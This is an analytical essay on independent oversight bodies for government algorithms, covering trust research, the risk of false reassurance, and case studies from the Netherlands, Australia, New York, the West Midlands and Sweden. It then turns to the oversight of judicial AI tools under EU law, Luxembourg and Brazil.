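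Most of the evidence for watchful trust comes from TiGRE, a European research project on trust in the regulation of food safety, finance and data protection. Maggetti, Papadopoulos and Guaschino (2023), in *Trust and Distrust in Regulatory Governance*, summarise its results. The researchers surveyed about 1,400 people inside the regulatory system in nine countries, including regulators, officials, and people from regulated companies and interest groups. They measured trust separately from watchfulness, by which they meant watching for anything the other party might do to harm one's interests.

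Many respondents said they had a lot of trust in their national regulator and also watched it closely. Where this combination was common, respondents also tended to think that regulation worked well. Maggetti and colleagues suggest that scrutiny gives regulators a reason to perform, and that blind trust could leave them open to capture. They conclude that governments should seek the best level of trust rather than the highest.

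But where watchfulness was very high, respondents were less accepting of the regulators' procedures and decision-making. *How trust matters for the performance and legitimacy of regulatory regimes* (Verhoest, Maggetti and colleagues, 2025) reports the same split. "Trust but verify" relationships went with better perceived performance, while perceived legitimacy was higher where people combined high trust with little distrust. If these links are causal, a government can't have both the most effective and the most widely accepted oversight at once.

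The surveys recorded opinions about performance, not outcomes such as contaminated food or lost savings. The direction of cause is also unclear, since a company that already thinks its regulator is unfair has good reason to watch it. And a bank that distrusts its regulator can hire lawyers, request meetings and read draft rules, whereas a benefits claimant who distrusts a fraud score can do little about it.

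Watchful trust seems to strengthen the case for oversight bodies, because somebody has to do the watching and an oversight body can do it for people who can't. The argument does defeat one reason for creating such a body, the hope of better poll ratings. This does little damage to Purves and Davis's position, since they were defending trust that people have grounds for, but it removes the only reason of a minister who funds a watchdog to make a controversial system more popular.

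The choice of goal also affects how the body is judged. Suppose it exposes several faulty tools in a year and public confidence falls. That year may be its most successful if its purpose is to help people judge which tools deserve trust. But if its purpose is to raise trust, the year will look like a failure, and ministers will be tempted to soften the body's reports.

Respondents to the TiGRE survey consistently rated regulators lower on benevolence, meaning concern for the respondents' interests, than on ability or integrity. Maggetti and his colleagues suspect that this is why people stay watchful. Claimants could likewise accept that the figures from an algorithm oversight body staffed by excellent statisticians are right, but doubt that the body cares what happens to them.

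### Building distrust into the rules

Maggetti connects watchful trust with proposals for "institutionalized distrust" in the oversight of AI, which borrow from the democratic tradition of checks and balances. Elections, limited terms of office and independent courts are all designed on the assumption that people with power may abuse it. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka argued that, paradoxically, citizens can risk trusting officials because institutions are designed this way.

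For algorithmic tools, the rules would have to assume that overseers can fail too. Agencies would have to test their officials in the loop, as Green proposes. Auditors would serve limited terms so they don't grow too close to the agencies they examine, though replacing them too often would lose their experience. Several people would decide whether a tool passes, claimants could appeal, and another body could check the auditors' work.

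O'Neill treats suspicion as harmful, while supporters of these rules treat it as a way to build trust. These views are partly compatible, because a claimant can benefit from a rule written by suspicious people without being suspicious herself. The rule may not make her more trusting, however. Sztompka's paradox is a theory about whole democracies, and the TiGRE results show only that people who watch regulators closely often also trust them. Neither establishes that giving an agency a stricter overseer makes its clients more trusting.

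### Approval for a tool that should not exist

The harshest objection is that an oversight body can do harm by reassuring people, even if it makes no mistakes. If it does miss faults, citizens who overestimate how many it catches will be too confident in the tools it clears, as the earlier arithmetic showed.

Suppose the benefits agency repairs its fraud score so thoroughly that investigators now find fraud in 500 of the 2,000 flagged households, with the same 25% rate among temporary and steady workers. The oversight body checks the figures and truthfully certifies that the score is more accurate than before and treats the two groups alike. The agency still freezes payments to 1,500 innocent families before investigating them. A councillor who thinks this is wrong now has to argue against a certified tool. Many people will assume the body found the freezes acceptable, although nobody asked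 it to judge them.

Green makes a related complaint about using officials to oversee algorithms, and European lawmakers also face the temptation to use human overseers as reassurance. According to In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, the EU's AI Act relies on human overseers to reduce the risks of AI, with the further aim of building trust and encouraging organisations to adopt it. These overseers operate particular systems and are not independent bodies, but a legislature that wants more adoption has a similar reason to favour a body that grants approvals.

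An oversight body could improve screening and still increase the number of bad tools in use, if its existence leads a government to adopt more tools. Suppose a city with no oversight body would adopt ten tools, four of which should never be used. Creating a body halves the proportion of such tools from 40% to 20%, but the council is reassured and adopts thirty, so six of them should never be used. The city also has 24 acceptable tools instead of six. This may be a good trade-off if the bad tools only waste money, but it is a terrible one if they lead to people being jailed or losing their children.

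The best reply is that governments adopt these tools without anyone's approval, as Wisconsin did with COMPAS and the Home Office did with its asylum summaries. If agencies would buy the tools anyway, refusing to create an oversight body protects nobody. A body that publishes error rates may even give opponents their best evidence. Without a count of the errors, the councillor who objects to freezing payments could not cite 1,500 innocent families.

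Legislators can also reduce the danger through the body's mandate, either by letting it ask whether an agency should use a tool at all, or by requiring it to state clearly that it has not considered this question and that an elected council must. Neither step is foolproof, since newspapers will put "approved" in the headline and leave out the rest. And the reply fails where a tool would not be adopted without oversight, for example when a council votes for facial recognition only because an amendment has added a watchdog.

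A few notorious failures are not enough to prove the critics' charge. O'Neill complains that commentators generalize from Enron's auditors to all auditors. A rise in public trust would not prove the charge either, because trust should rise if the tool is sound.

A survey experiment could better test the charge that oversight bodies give false reassurance. Researchers would describe a government tool to randomly chosen groups, varying the tool's quality and the oversight body's powers. If people accepted the tool just as readily when the body could only read what the agency sent as when it had stronger powers, they would be responding to the body's name. If they accepted a tool with a known fault because a body oversaw it, the reassurance would be false. The charge would look weak if acceptance rose only when the body had real powers, or fell when the body reported problems.

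Experiments on the public would not show how oversight affects the people who buy the tools. To study them, researchers would have to compare similar governments with and without oversight bodies, and see whether those with bodies adopted more high-stakes tools and kept them longer after problems emerged. Minutes of council debates could show whether members with doubts changed their votes when someone promised oversight. Researchers could also check a body's record. If it has examined fifty tools and never advised an agency to abandon one, the tools may all have been sound, but critics could reasonably question its reviews.

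### Where the two sides part

Much of the disagreement depends on facts about real oversight bodies, starting with whether anybody notices them. The hope that a body will reassure claimants and the fear that it will alarm them both assume that claimants know it exists. If hardly any do, it will have almost no direct effect on public trust. It could still influence the councillors, judges and agency heads who read its reports, and they would then be the main people at risk of false reassurance.

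Scholars also disagree about whether oversight bodies find faults and get them fixed. Purves and Davis expect experts with access to the code and the results to learn things that nobody else can. Power's account of auditing suggests these bodies will drift towards checking procedures. A body's record of tools changed, suspended or withdrawn would be better evidence on this than its legal powers, although a short record could also mean agencies have become more careful.

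Critics also doubt that an oversight body can stay independent, because they expect it to adopt the views of the agencies it deals with every week. Defenders believe that appointment rules, secure budgets and publicity can keep it independent. This matters because a captured body is worse than none if the public still believes it.

Finally, a body could do everything its defenders hope and still be a poor use of money. O'Neill calls systems of accountability "rather expensive beasts", and part of the expense is the time staff spend supplying evidence. Defenders can point to the harm from errors like those in Michigan's food assistance, but the benefits of oversight should be compared with what the agency could achieve by spending the same money on testing its own software or hiring more caseworkers.

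## What oversight bodies for government agencies have done

Outside bodies have found serious faults in government software, and agencies have changed or withdrawn tools while those bodies were questioning them. In most well-documented cases, though, someone else, usually claimants or journalists, noticed the fault first. One body made things worse by publishing a report that left out its doubts about whether a scheme was legal.

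### The Dutch benefits scandal and the Court of Audit

From the mid-2000s until 2019, the Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of abusing childcare benefits. It often demanded a whole year's payments back over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, which left many families deep in debt. To help choose whom to check, the office used a risk model that scored applications. Officials examined the ones with the highest scores, and for some years, not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score.

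In 2017 the National Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the Dutch government, criticised the treatment of more than 200 of these families and recommended compensation. He could not order it, and the families waited for years. The data protection authority, which can demand documents and impose fines, reported in July 2020 that the tax office's use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the office €2.75 million in December 2021. Its findings had legal force but came too late to protect the parents. The tax office had already removed nationality from the model before the report appeared, under pressure from parents, journalists and members of parliament.

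In February 2020, after campaign groups sued, the district court in The Hague stopped another Dutch fraud tool, SyRI, which combined records from several agencies to pick out people who might be cheating on benefits or taxes. The court ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The government had kept the risk model secret, so the judges could not check how it worked. They counted this against the government, whereas in *Loomis* the secrecy of the method had hurt the defendant.

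In January 2023 the data protection authority opened a unit to coordinate the supervision of algorithms. The unit gathers signs of risk from different sectors, publishes regular reports and brings together the many regulators whose work involves algorithms. It cannot fine agencies itself, and much of its visible work has been issuing warnings. According to DutchNews' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024), the authority was still warning about discriminatory government algorithms more than three years after the benefits scandal brought down the cabinet.

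The student finance agency used an algorithm to decide which students to check for falsely claiming the higher grant for those living away from home. Journalists reported in June 2023 that the accusations fell heavily on students with a migration background, and the agency soon stopped using the algorithm. The authority formally concluded in November 2024 that the agency had discriminated.

The Netherlands Court of Audit has a better record of finding faults before a scandal. It is the national audit office, not a court of law, and it chooses its own subjects instead of waiting for complaints. It can't order an agency to stop using a tool, but it reports to parliament. *Understanding algorithms* (2021) sets out the Court's framework for auditing algorithms, which covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, IT controls such as access and back-ups, and ethics. The Court seems to have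 had little trouble getting information. In the preface to *Aandacht voor algoritmes* (2021), the auditors thanked ministries for supplying everything they had asked for, even during the Covid-19 pandemic.

The next year the Court applied the framework in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), using a risk analysis to select nine algorithms in nine organisations. Three met all the basic requirements and six did not (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). The six exposed the government to risks including poor control over an algorithm's performance, bias and data leaks. The trade publication Computable named the police, the justice ministry's migration directorate and the agency for identity data among the organisations whose algorithms fell short in several respects.

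The auditors did not choose the nine algorithms at random, so the six failures don't give a failure rate for the whole Dutch government. An algorithm can also fail the audit without making wrong decisions. An agency that gives too many employees access to a system fails on IT controls even if every score is correct. Power's worry that auditors drift towards whatever is easy to check partly applies here. But the framework also covers the model, its data and its ethics, and the full Dutch report by the Court (Algemene Rekenkamer) has a separate set of conclusions on bias, alongside others on agreements with outside suppliers, IT management and ministries' supervision of institutions at arm's length.

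The state secretary for digitisation responded quickly to the audit, saying she would work with the organisations on the shortcomings and wanted to tell parliament about any further measures before the summer. Her response is good evidence that the Court got a minister's attention, but weaker evidence that the six algorithms improved.

DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that in 2024 the Court counted 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tested, and that around half lacked a proper risk assessment. Only 5% appeared in the official algorithm register. Even if the organisations had repaired all six failing algorithms from 2022, outside auditors had still not examined hundreds of other systems.

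### Australia after Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits, ran from 2015 to 2019 and relied on a simple calculation that anybody could have checked. The software took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. For example, a woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, lose her job, and then claim benefits and truthfully report no income. Her tax record would show A$26,000, which the software would average to A$1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. It would treat her as having hidden that income, and she would have to find old payslips to prove otherwise.

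The robodebt scheme raised more than A$1.7 billion in debts, according to iTnews' *Gov agencies must allow investigator access to IT systems under robodebt bill*, and the government agreed to a A$1.8 billion settlement in 2020. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies and can also open inquiries on his own initiative, published a report on the scheme in 2017, while it was still running. His office had drafted text about whether the scheme was legal, but left it out of the report.

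A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to call witnesses, later condemned the Ombudsman's investigation of Robodebt. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* quotes its finding that the Ombudsman's report gave the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy which enabled it to continue". The Commission said the investigation "did more harm than good", because the scheme's supporters could use it to deflect criticism from advocacy groups, the press and political opponents. Robodebt is the clearest case of the false reassurance that critics of oversight fear.

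Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman during the 2017 inquiry, but that there was not enough admissible evidence to prove a criminal offence (NACC (2026)). The Ombudsman had no direct access to agencies' IT systems, although the federal Auditor-General did. iTnews reports that the Royal Commission noted that investigators would not need such access if agencies cooperated in good faith.

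Better access would have helped against the deception, but the Ombudsman's staff already suspected a legal problem and could have published their doubts without it. In the end, a welfare recipient, Deanna Amato, challenged her debt in the Federal Court with the help of a legal aid service. The government conceded in November 2019 that the debt was unlawful.

Parliament has since strengthened the Ombudsman's powers. An Act that took effect in February 2025 requires agency heads to provide "full, free and direct access to relevant records", as the Australian Public Service Commission's *Enhanced oversight of the APS* explains. Investigators can now ask for an agency laptop to look at records themselves. Officials must use their best endeavours to help and may face sanctions if they don't.

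The government has moved much more slowly on the Royal Commission's proposal for a specialist body. In Recommendation 17.1, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) asked the government to consider a legal framework under which people could seek a review of automated decisions and independent experts could see the business rules and algorithms. In Recommendation 17.2, it asked the government to consider creating or expanding a body to monitor and audit automated decisions for technical quality, fairness, bias and ease of use. The government accepted both recommendations. The Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) lists both as "ongoing" and, on the second, commits the government to "consider" such a body.

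The government then held a public consultation, which closed in January 2025 (Attorney-General's Department, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025). In July 2026 it gave the Attorney-General the job of developing a framework (iTnews, *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*). In September 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill to carry out both recommendations, telling parliament that "there are still no guardrails" (The Medical Republic, *No more Robodebt*). An article on her website, *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), says the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is developing its own safeguards.

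In November 2026 the government proposed an AI safety regulator after an AI agent accessed a data portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme (iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*). Such a regulator might not have the power to audit the rules an agency uses to calculate pensions. Many definitions of AI would also exclude Robodebt's averaging, which was ordinary arithmetic.

Meanwhile, two more automated systems went wrong. In 2022 Australia's parliament changed the rules for cancelling the benefits of job seekers who persistently miss required activities, but the software in the first system kept following the old law. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025), it cancelled payments between April 2022 and July 2024 without the oversight that the law now required. The Ombudsman found that these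 cancellations were unlawful and that the employment department had not set up a digital protections framework that parliament had required more than three years earlier.

This was partly a success for the Ombudsman. The agencies accepted all seven recommendations, and cancellations were on hold when he reported. But he did not discover the possible problem himself, because the department told him about it in December 2024. He established that the cancellations were illegal, said so publicly, and pushed the agencies to repair the process. His office had failed to make such a public statement in 2017.

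The other system decides how much home care older Australians receive. An assessor enters answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool, and algorithms set the person's funding level and priority. Assessors have no legal power to change the result, even if they think it is clinically wrong. The tool drew hundreds of complaints after its launch in November 2025. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Ombudsman was investigating those complaints but not the tool itself, and that critics mocked this distinction.

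EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that by October the Ombudsman had gone further and found that the health department had administered the system unreasonably. He called the tool a "technological black box" and said the department had failed to comply with recommendations 17.1 and 17.2. The department pointed to 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023, but the Ombudsman replied that these had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

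His investigation found that assessors lacked a power they needed and that the public lacked an explanation. It did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically right, so he could not say how often it got people's care wrong. An auditor with clinical and statistical staff could have drawn a sample of cases, had experienced assessors judge them independently, and compared their answers with the algorithm's. This is roughly the work that recommendation 17.2 envisaged, and no Australian body is responsible for doing it.

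The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, shortly before the Ombudsman's report. The Ombudsman welcomed this but was not sure that outside experts could use it to reproduce results. He recommended a law that would let officials substitute their own decision when the algorithm's result is inappropriate. The department only "noted" the recommendation and pointed to a narrower route for complex cases. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027 and has promised to publish an independent review of the algorithms in the first half of that year.

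It is hard to know how much of this the Ombudsman caused. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that the Senate had already passed a bill for a human override against the government's wishes, and that the minister had promised his own version by early July. Chaney credits the change to complaints, the Ombudsman's inquiry and what she calls a Senate revolt. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) covers a Senate committee's interim report in late November, which again called for immediate legislation. The government made its first concession months before the Ombudsman published anything, though the open inquiry may have made the minister more willing to concede.

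### New York City's task force

In 2017 James Vacca, a New York City Council member, proposed making city agencies publish the source code of tools they used to target services, impose penalties or direct police. City officials objected, and the council passed a weaker law that created the Automated Decision Systems Task Force to study the subject. Its members included academics, advocates and city officials. The task force could recommend rules for the city's tools, but it couldn't compel agencies to show it any of them, and the law let agencies withhold proprietary information.

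At a council hearing in April 2019, nearly a year after the mayor had named the task force's members, some of them, including the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich, complained that the city had still not given them the information they needed about the tools it used. They argued that without this information the task force could produce only general principles. Its final report, in November 2019, contained general recommendations and did not evaluate any particular tool. The AI Now Institute, a research centre whose co-founder sat on the task force, published a critical "shadow report" the following month.

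The task force had neither the factors nor the case files, so it could not have found a fault like the one in the invented benefits agency's fraud score. Some members may have disagreed about what to recommend even with full access, but the lack of access was a more basic problem.

After the final report, Mayor Bill de Blasio created the post of Algorithms Management and Policy Officer within his administration. His successor, Eric Adams, eliminated the post in January 2022 and moved its duties to the city's technology office. A law passed that year requires agencies to report annually on the algorithmic tools they use, which gives the public at least some of the list the task force had wanted.

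The New York State Comptroller's office, which is outside the city government, then did what the task force couldn't. It audited the use of AI in four city agencies, including the police and child welfare services, and concluded in February 2023 that the city had no effective framework for governing it. The Comptroller has legal authority to audit the city and a permanent staff to do it. In 2025 the city council took up a package of bills called the GUARD Act, which included an office of algorithmic accountability to assess agencies' tools. An office that new could not have much of a record by late 2026.

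### Advice to the police in the West Midlands

West Midlands Police, one of England's largest forces, has had a data ethics committee since 2019. The force and the region's elected police commissioner set it up to review projects, many of them from the force's data laboratory. The committee's independent members can advise the force to go ahead with a project, change it, supply more information about it or drop it, but the chief constable decides. The committee publishes its papers and minutes, which is unusual for a body that advises on police technology.

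Its best-known case concerns a model for predicting who would commit serious violence with a gun or knife. The force led this work for a Home Office-funded national programme. In 2020 the developers found an error in how they had assembled the training data. They had reported accuracy of up to 75%, but it fell below 20% after they corrected the error. The committee advised against continuing with the model in that form, and police never used it in live operations.

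The committee did not find the error, and probably could not have, because its members read proposals and question the people who write them but don't run the code. It was still useful, because the developers had to explain the drop in accuracy to outsiders and the committee's published papers let journalists report the story. A force without such a committee could have quietly shelved the model or continued with it.

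Marion Oswald, the legal scholar who chaired the committee, has studied it in several publications, including an article on a "three-pillar approach" to police technology (2022) and a later preliminary study with colleagues. She sees value in independent ethical advice given early, while a force can still change its plans. She also argues that advice is not enough without clear law, scientific standards and accountability. Because she led the committee, Oswald knows it better than an outside researcher could, but she is not a neutral judge of it.

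A committee that reviews projects also misses software that is never submitted as a project. In January 2026 the force's chief constable told MPs that a police intelligence report contained false information from Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant, about a football match that had not taken place. Someone had asked Copilot a question and trusted the answer. Few ethics committees could catch such an error in a quarterly meeting, but a committee could press the force for rules on using AI assistants.

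Facial recognition has prompted calls for stronger oversight. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased. In 2022 Matthew Ryder, a barrister whom the Ada Lovelace Institute had asked to review the law, recommended new legislation and clearer, better-resourced oversight of biometric technology, which identifies people by physical features. Responsibility was then divided among several bodies, including the data protection regulator and a commissioner for biometrics and surveillance cameras.

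In December 2025, the Home Office opened a consultation on a legal framework for police facial recognition. It proposed a single oversight body and asked which powers the body should have. It also released the National Physical Laboratory's tests of the software that police use to search for a face among stored custody photographs. The laboratory, a government-owned measurement institute, found that at some settings the software wrongly returned black and Asian people much more often than white people.

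Those tests are a good argument for giving any new regulator a laboratory, or the money to hire one, and the power to make police forces change the settings or switch the software off. Somebody has to run thousands of known faces through the system, at the settings the police use, to learn that the errors fall unevenly.

### A Swedish fraud model withdrawn during an inquiry

Försäkringskassan, Sweden's social insurance agency, pays parents who stay home from work to care for a sick child. It used a machine-learning model to choose which claims to investigate for fraud. In November 2024 the journalists' organisation Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet reported that the model disproportionately flagged some groups, including women and people with a foreign background. The data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025 after that report, according to Computer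 Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*.

IMY can order an organisation to stop processing data and can fine it. IMY (2025) began by asking the agency, in a letter dated 19 June 2025, how it selected parents for checks and what part AI or an algorithm played. The agency answered on 5 September that it had used a machine-learning risk profile but had taken it out of use just over a month before, and had no plans to bring it back for this benefit.

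IMY closed the case in November. It saw no ground for further investigation because the processing it had meant to examine had ended (*Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, 2025). The decision is barely a page long and does not find that the model was unlawful or discriminatory.

The inquiry probably contributed to the withdrawal, since the agency had kept the model for months after the newspaper stories but dropped it within weeks of the regulator's letter. The agency could also have had other reasons, such as a planned replacement or the burden of defending an unpopular system. If the inquiry did cause the withdrawal, IMY achieved this by asking questions it had the legal power to follow up, without exposing a fault.

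An outside body, Sweden's inspectorate for social insurance (ISF), had examined the agency's profiling in 2018 and concluded that the model as then designed did not treat people equally. The agency disputed the analysis and went on using profiling. ISF could investigate and publish but couldn't order a change. The journalists obtained data that ISF had collected for its study, so its work did contribute to the outcome six years later.

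The case ended quickly in 2025, without a ruling on whether Swedish law allowed the model. Parents are no longer subject to it, but other agencies with similar models have no decision to follow. Agencies could also conclude that they can avoid a ruling by withdrawing a tool in time. Försäkringskassan has not given up risk profiles. *Plan för genomförande av uppdrag att förebygga FUT inom sjukpenning* (2026) describes the agency's existing profile for sickness benefit. The government had asked the agency to consider using employers' monthly tax returns in such profiles.

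### Powers and results compared

| Body and case | Power | Access to the tool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch data protection authority, childcare benefits | Investigate, order changes, fine | Could demand documents | Found discrimination and imposed a fine, after the tax office had changed the model |
| Netherlands Court of Audit, nine algorithms | Audit and report | Got the information it asked for | Six failed, and a minister promised to address the shortcomings |
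| Australian Ombudsman, Robodebt, 2017 | Investigate and recommend | No direct access to IT systems, and an official misled him | Scheme continued for two more years |
| Australian Ombudsman, cancelled benefits, 2025 | Investigate and recommend | Direct access to records from February 2025 | Found cancellations unlawful, and agencies accepted all seven recommendations |
| Australian Ombudsman, aged care, 2026 | Investigate and recommend | Direct access to records, but no test of accuracy | Department published more information but only "noted" the main recommendation |
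| New York City task force | Recommend rules | Little information about the city's tools | No tool examined |
| West Midlands committee, violence model | Advise | Papers and questions to developers | Advised against a model after developers found an error, and police never used it |
| Swedish data protection authority, parental benefit | Investigate, order changes, fine | Written questions | Agency withdrew the model, and the authority made no finding |

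In these cases, access to information is the power most clearly associated with finding faults. The Court of Audit got the information it asked for and found problems that nobody had complained about, while the New York task force got very little and found none. Robodebt shows that a right to ask questions is much less useful if officials answer dishonestly and investigators can't examine the evidence themselves.

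The link between a body's formal powers and whether agencies correct their systems is weaker. Both data protection authorities could order an agency to stop, but neither needed to because the agency had already changed or dropped its model. The Australian Ombudsman had no power to issue orders, but in 2025 he could show that agencies were breaking the law, and they accepted all his recommendations. In 2026, when his main recommendation required new legislation and affected a limited budget, the department declined to commit to it. Agencies seem to make corrections more readily when the remedy costs little and they are clearly breaking the law, whatever the body's powers.

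Journalists, angry claimants or members of parliament were also pressing for change in the childcare, Robodebt, aged care and Swedish cases. When an agency withdraws a tool after both a newspaper story and a regulator's letter, outsiders cannot tell which of them mattered. The oversight body may only have confirmed a decision that political pressure had already forced, or the story might have faded without the body's inquiry.

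The cases described here are also unrepresentative, because most are famous for something that went badly wrong. When a regulator persuades an agency to fix a model before launch, there is no scandal, so such successes are underrepresented. Faults that neither regulators nor journalists found are missing too, and they would count against the oversight bodies.

Eight rows would be too few even if they had been drawn at random. Suppose, for illustration, that bodies with strong access get 70% of faults corrected and bodies with weak access get 40%. Even with this large difference, if there were four cases of each, the strong group would show no more corrections than the weak group about 29% of the time. If access made no difference and both groups had a rate of 50%, the strong group would still show more corrections about 36% of the time.

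## Overseeing the tools that judges use

The bodies that check welfare agencies and police forces mostly have no power over courts. Judicial independence means that nobody outside a court may tell a judge how to decide a case, and a government that could inspect, alter or switch off the software behind bail decisions might use that power to influence those decisions. If the courts check their own software instead, they have a stake in what they find.

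A justice minister who thinks judges release too many defendants can't order a judge to detain anybody. But if he controls the body that approves the courts' risk tool, he could have it lower the cut-off for "high risk" from eight to six, which would label thousands more defendants high risk. A court system that supervises itself has a different problem. If it has cited a tool in thousands of rulings, it has a lot to lose from a finding that the tool doesn't work, because prisoners would use that finding to appeal, and judges from the same system would hear the appeals.

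### Checking a tool and reviewing a judgment

An overseer can avoid much of the conflict by examining the tool in general and leaving individual judgments to appeal courts. Suppose a tool labels 2,000 defendants in a county as high risk, judges release 500 of them anyway, and police rearrest 100 of those. The overseer can report that four in five were not rearrested and ask whether "high risk" is a fair label, without saying whether a judge should have detained any of them. An appeal court can free one defendant, but, as in *Loomis*, it usually sees too little evidence to assess the tool.

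A finding about the tool doesn't settle whether a judgment was right. A judge who relied on a bad score may have had good independent reasons for the same sentence. Judges can also misread the law even when the score is good.

Language models make the separation harder. To learn whether judges catch a drafting program's mistakes, auditors would have to compare its drafts with the final judgments. That comparison would reveal what each judge kept and changed, and many legal systems keep judges' deliberations secret.

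### Courts under European data protection law

The data protection authorities that investigated the Dutch tax office and the Swedish benefits agency can't investigate judges in the same way. Article 55(3) of the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, denies them power over courts "acting in their judicial capacity". Custers, Louis and colleagues (2022) point out in *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes?* that this applies even if the judges agree to be supervised.

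The exclusion covers more than rulings. Dutch courts routinely let journalists see some documents before a hearing. Lexxion's *AG Bobek Reads the Judicial Capacity Exception Broadly* describes how people whose papers were shared this way complained to the Dutch authority, which replied that it was not competent to examine the complaint. The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted this broad reading of the exclusion in *X, Z v Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (2022). According to the law firm Wiggin's summary, the court reasoned that outside supervision of such choices could undermine judicial independence in general. Since the exclusion covers sharing documents with journalists, it almost certainly also covers a judge's use of a risk score before setting bail.

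The GDPR's preamble lets countries give this supervision to bodies inside the judicial system, and their arrangements vary widely. Custers and colleagues compared 30 European countries in 2020 and found that most let the ordinary data protection authority supervise a court's administrative work but not its judicial work. Others exclude courts entirely, which can leave them with little or no supervision. In some countries the justice ministry supervises the courts' data, which gives the executive the role that the exclusion was meant to deny it.

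In Denmark, the president of each court is responsible for its judicial data. Bulgaria uses an inspectorate attached to its Supreme Judicial Council, and parliament elects the inspectors. National law determines what such a body may inspect or stop, but its job is to oversee the use of personal data. It might well check whether a court may lawfully use a defendant's school record in a score without ever testing whether the score has any predictive value.

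### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is meant to help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. *Recital 61*, part of the Act's preamble, gives bias, errors and opacity as the reasons. Providers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it.

The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples of programs that are high-risk and programs that aren't. A program that drafts the reasoning of a judgment is high-risk, as is one that reads the facts of a case and picks the relevant precedents. Transcription software and programs that assign cases by workload are not. The Commission also does not count programs that build a timeline from the evidence as high-risk, because they only organise the material. This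 seems too generous, since a timeline that omits an event could mislead a judge just as a summary that omits an arrest could mislead an asylum official.

Each member state chooses its own overseer, which must be the data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions, according to *Article 74* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act. The overseer gets full access to the provider's documentation and to the data used to build and test the system. It can demand the source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and other tests have proved insufficient. EU product law also lets the overseer restrict or ban a system if the provider won't correct it. But the overseer's work must "in no way affect the independence of judicial authorities".

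These access rights apply to the provider, which will often be a company, so an inspector could examine a drafting program without involving a judge. It is much less clear how far the protection for judges would limit a ban. A court that lost its drafting program midway through a long trial could call this interference. The overseer could reply that banning a product doesn't dictate how any judge decides. The overseer's argument seems stronger, but judges would make the final ruling on it.

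The high-risk rules don't apply yet, so there is no enforcement record. They were due to start in August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them for court tools until 2 December 2027. The stated reasons were delays in technical standards and in setting up national supervision. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most member states were behind schedule a week before their August 2025 deadline for naming authorities. Older systems that public authorities already use may have until August 2030 to comply.

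The same regulation gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for overseeing many systems whose provider also built the underlying model. The European Commission's *Article 75* makes an exception for the administration of justice, so the national overseer remains responsible for a drafting program for judges even if the same company built the program and its model.

### Luxembourg's reluctant overseer

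A Luxembourg government bill would make the Autorité de contrôle judiciaire, which already supervises the courts' use of personal data, responsible for overseeing the tools that judges use. According to its *Avis sur le projet de loi n°8476* (2026), the authority could demand technical documents, inspect without warning, open investigations on its own initiative, order corrections, ban a system and impose penalties. It would not have to examine every system before use.

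The body doubts that it could do the work as it stands. Its members know the justice system well but know less about AI and computing, so it would need more staff or some other solution. It also expects many conflicts of interest, because the heads of the courts would authorise tools for their own courts and then help supervise them, and the courts' own IT staff would have written some of the software. Those staff have already built one program, which replaces names in published judgments and poses minimal risk.

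Despite these doubts, the body asked for a wider mandate. The bill limits it to judicial functions and makes the national data protection commission the default overseer for everything else. The body wants to oversee every AI system that courts and prosecutors use, arguing that they will share the same systems and don't need two overseers. But this would put all of these tools under people who admit that they lack the expertise.

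### Brazil's judicial committee and Europe's advisers

In Brazil the judiciary regulates its own AI, but outsiders hold some seats on the bodies responsible. The National Council of Justice, which supervises the administration of the courts, has fifteen members. Nine are judges, and the others are prosecutors, lawyers and two citizens chosen by Congress. In March 2025 the council issued Resolution 615, which created a national committee on AI in the judiciary. Judges sit on it alongside representatives of groups such as the bar and public defenders.

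Courts must register their tools on a shared platform called Sinapses, and the committee can move a tool into a different risk class. High-risk tools need regular audits. If a tool turns out to discriminate, the court must suspend or correct it, and must abandon it if nobody can remove the bias. The resolution also bans tools that rate a person's likelihood of reoffending to justify a judicial decision, so a Brazilian judge apparently could not cite a COMPAS score as the judge in Wisconsin did.

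Brazil is more relaxed than the EU about drafting. It treats drafting help as low risk as long as a judge supervises the work and settles the final text. This relies on judges to catch errors, and Green's evidence suggests that many will miss them.

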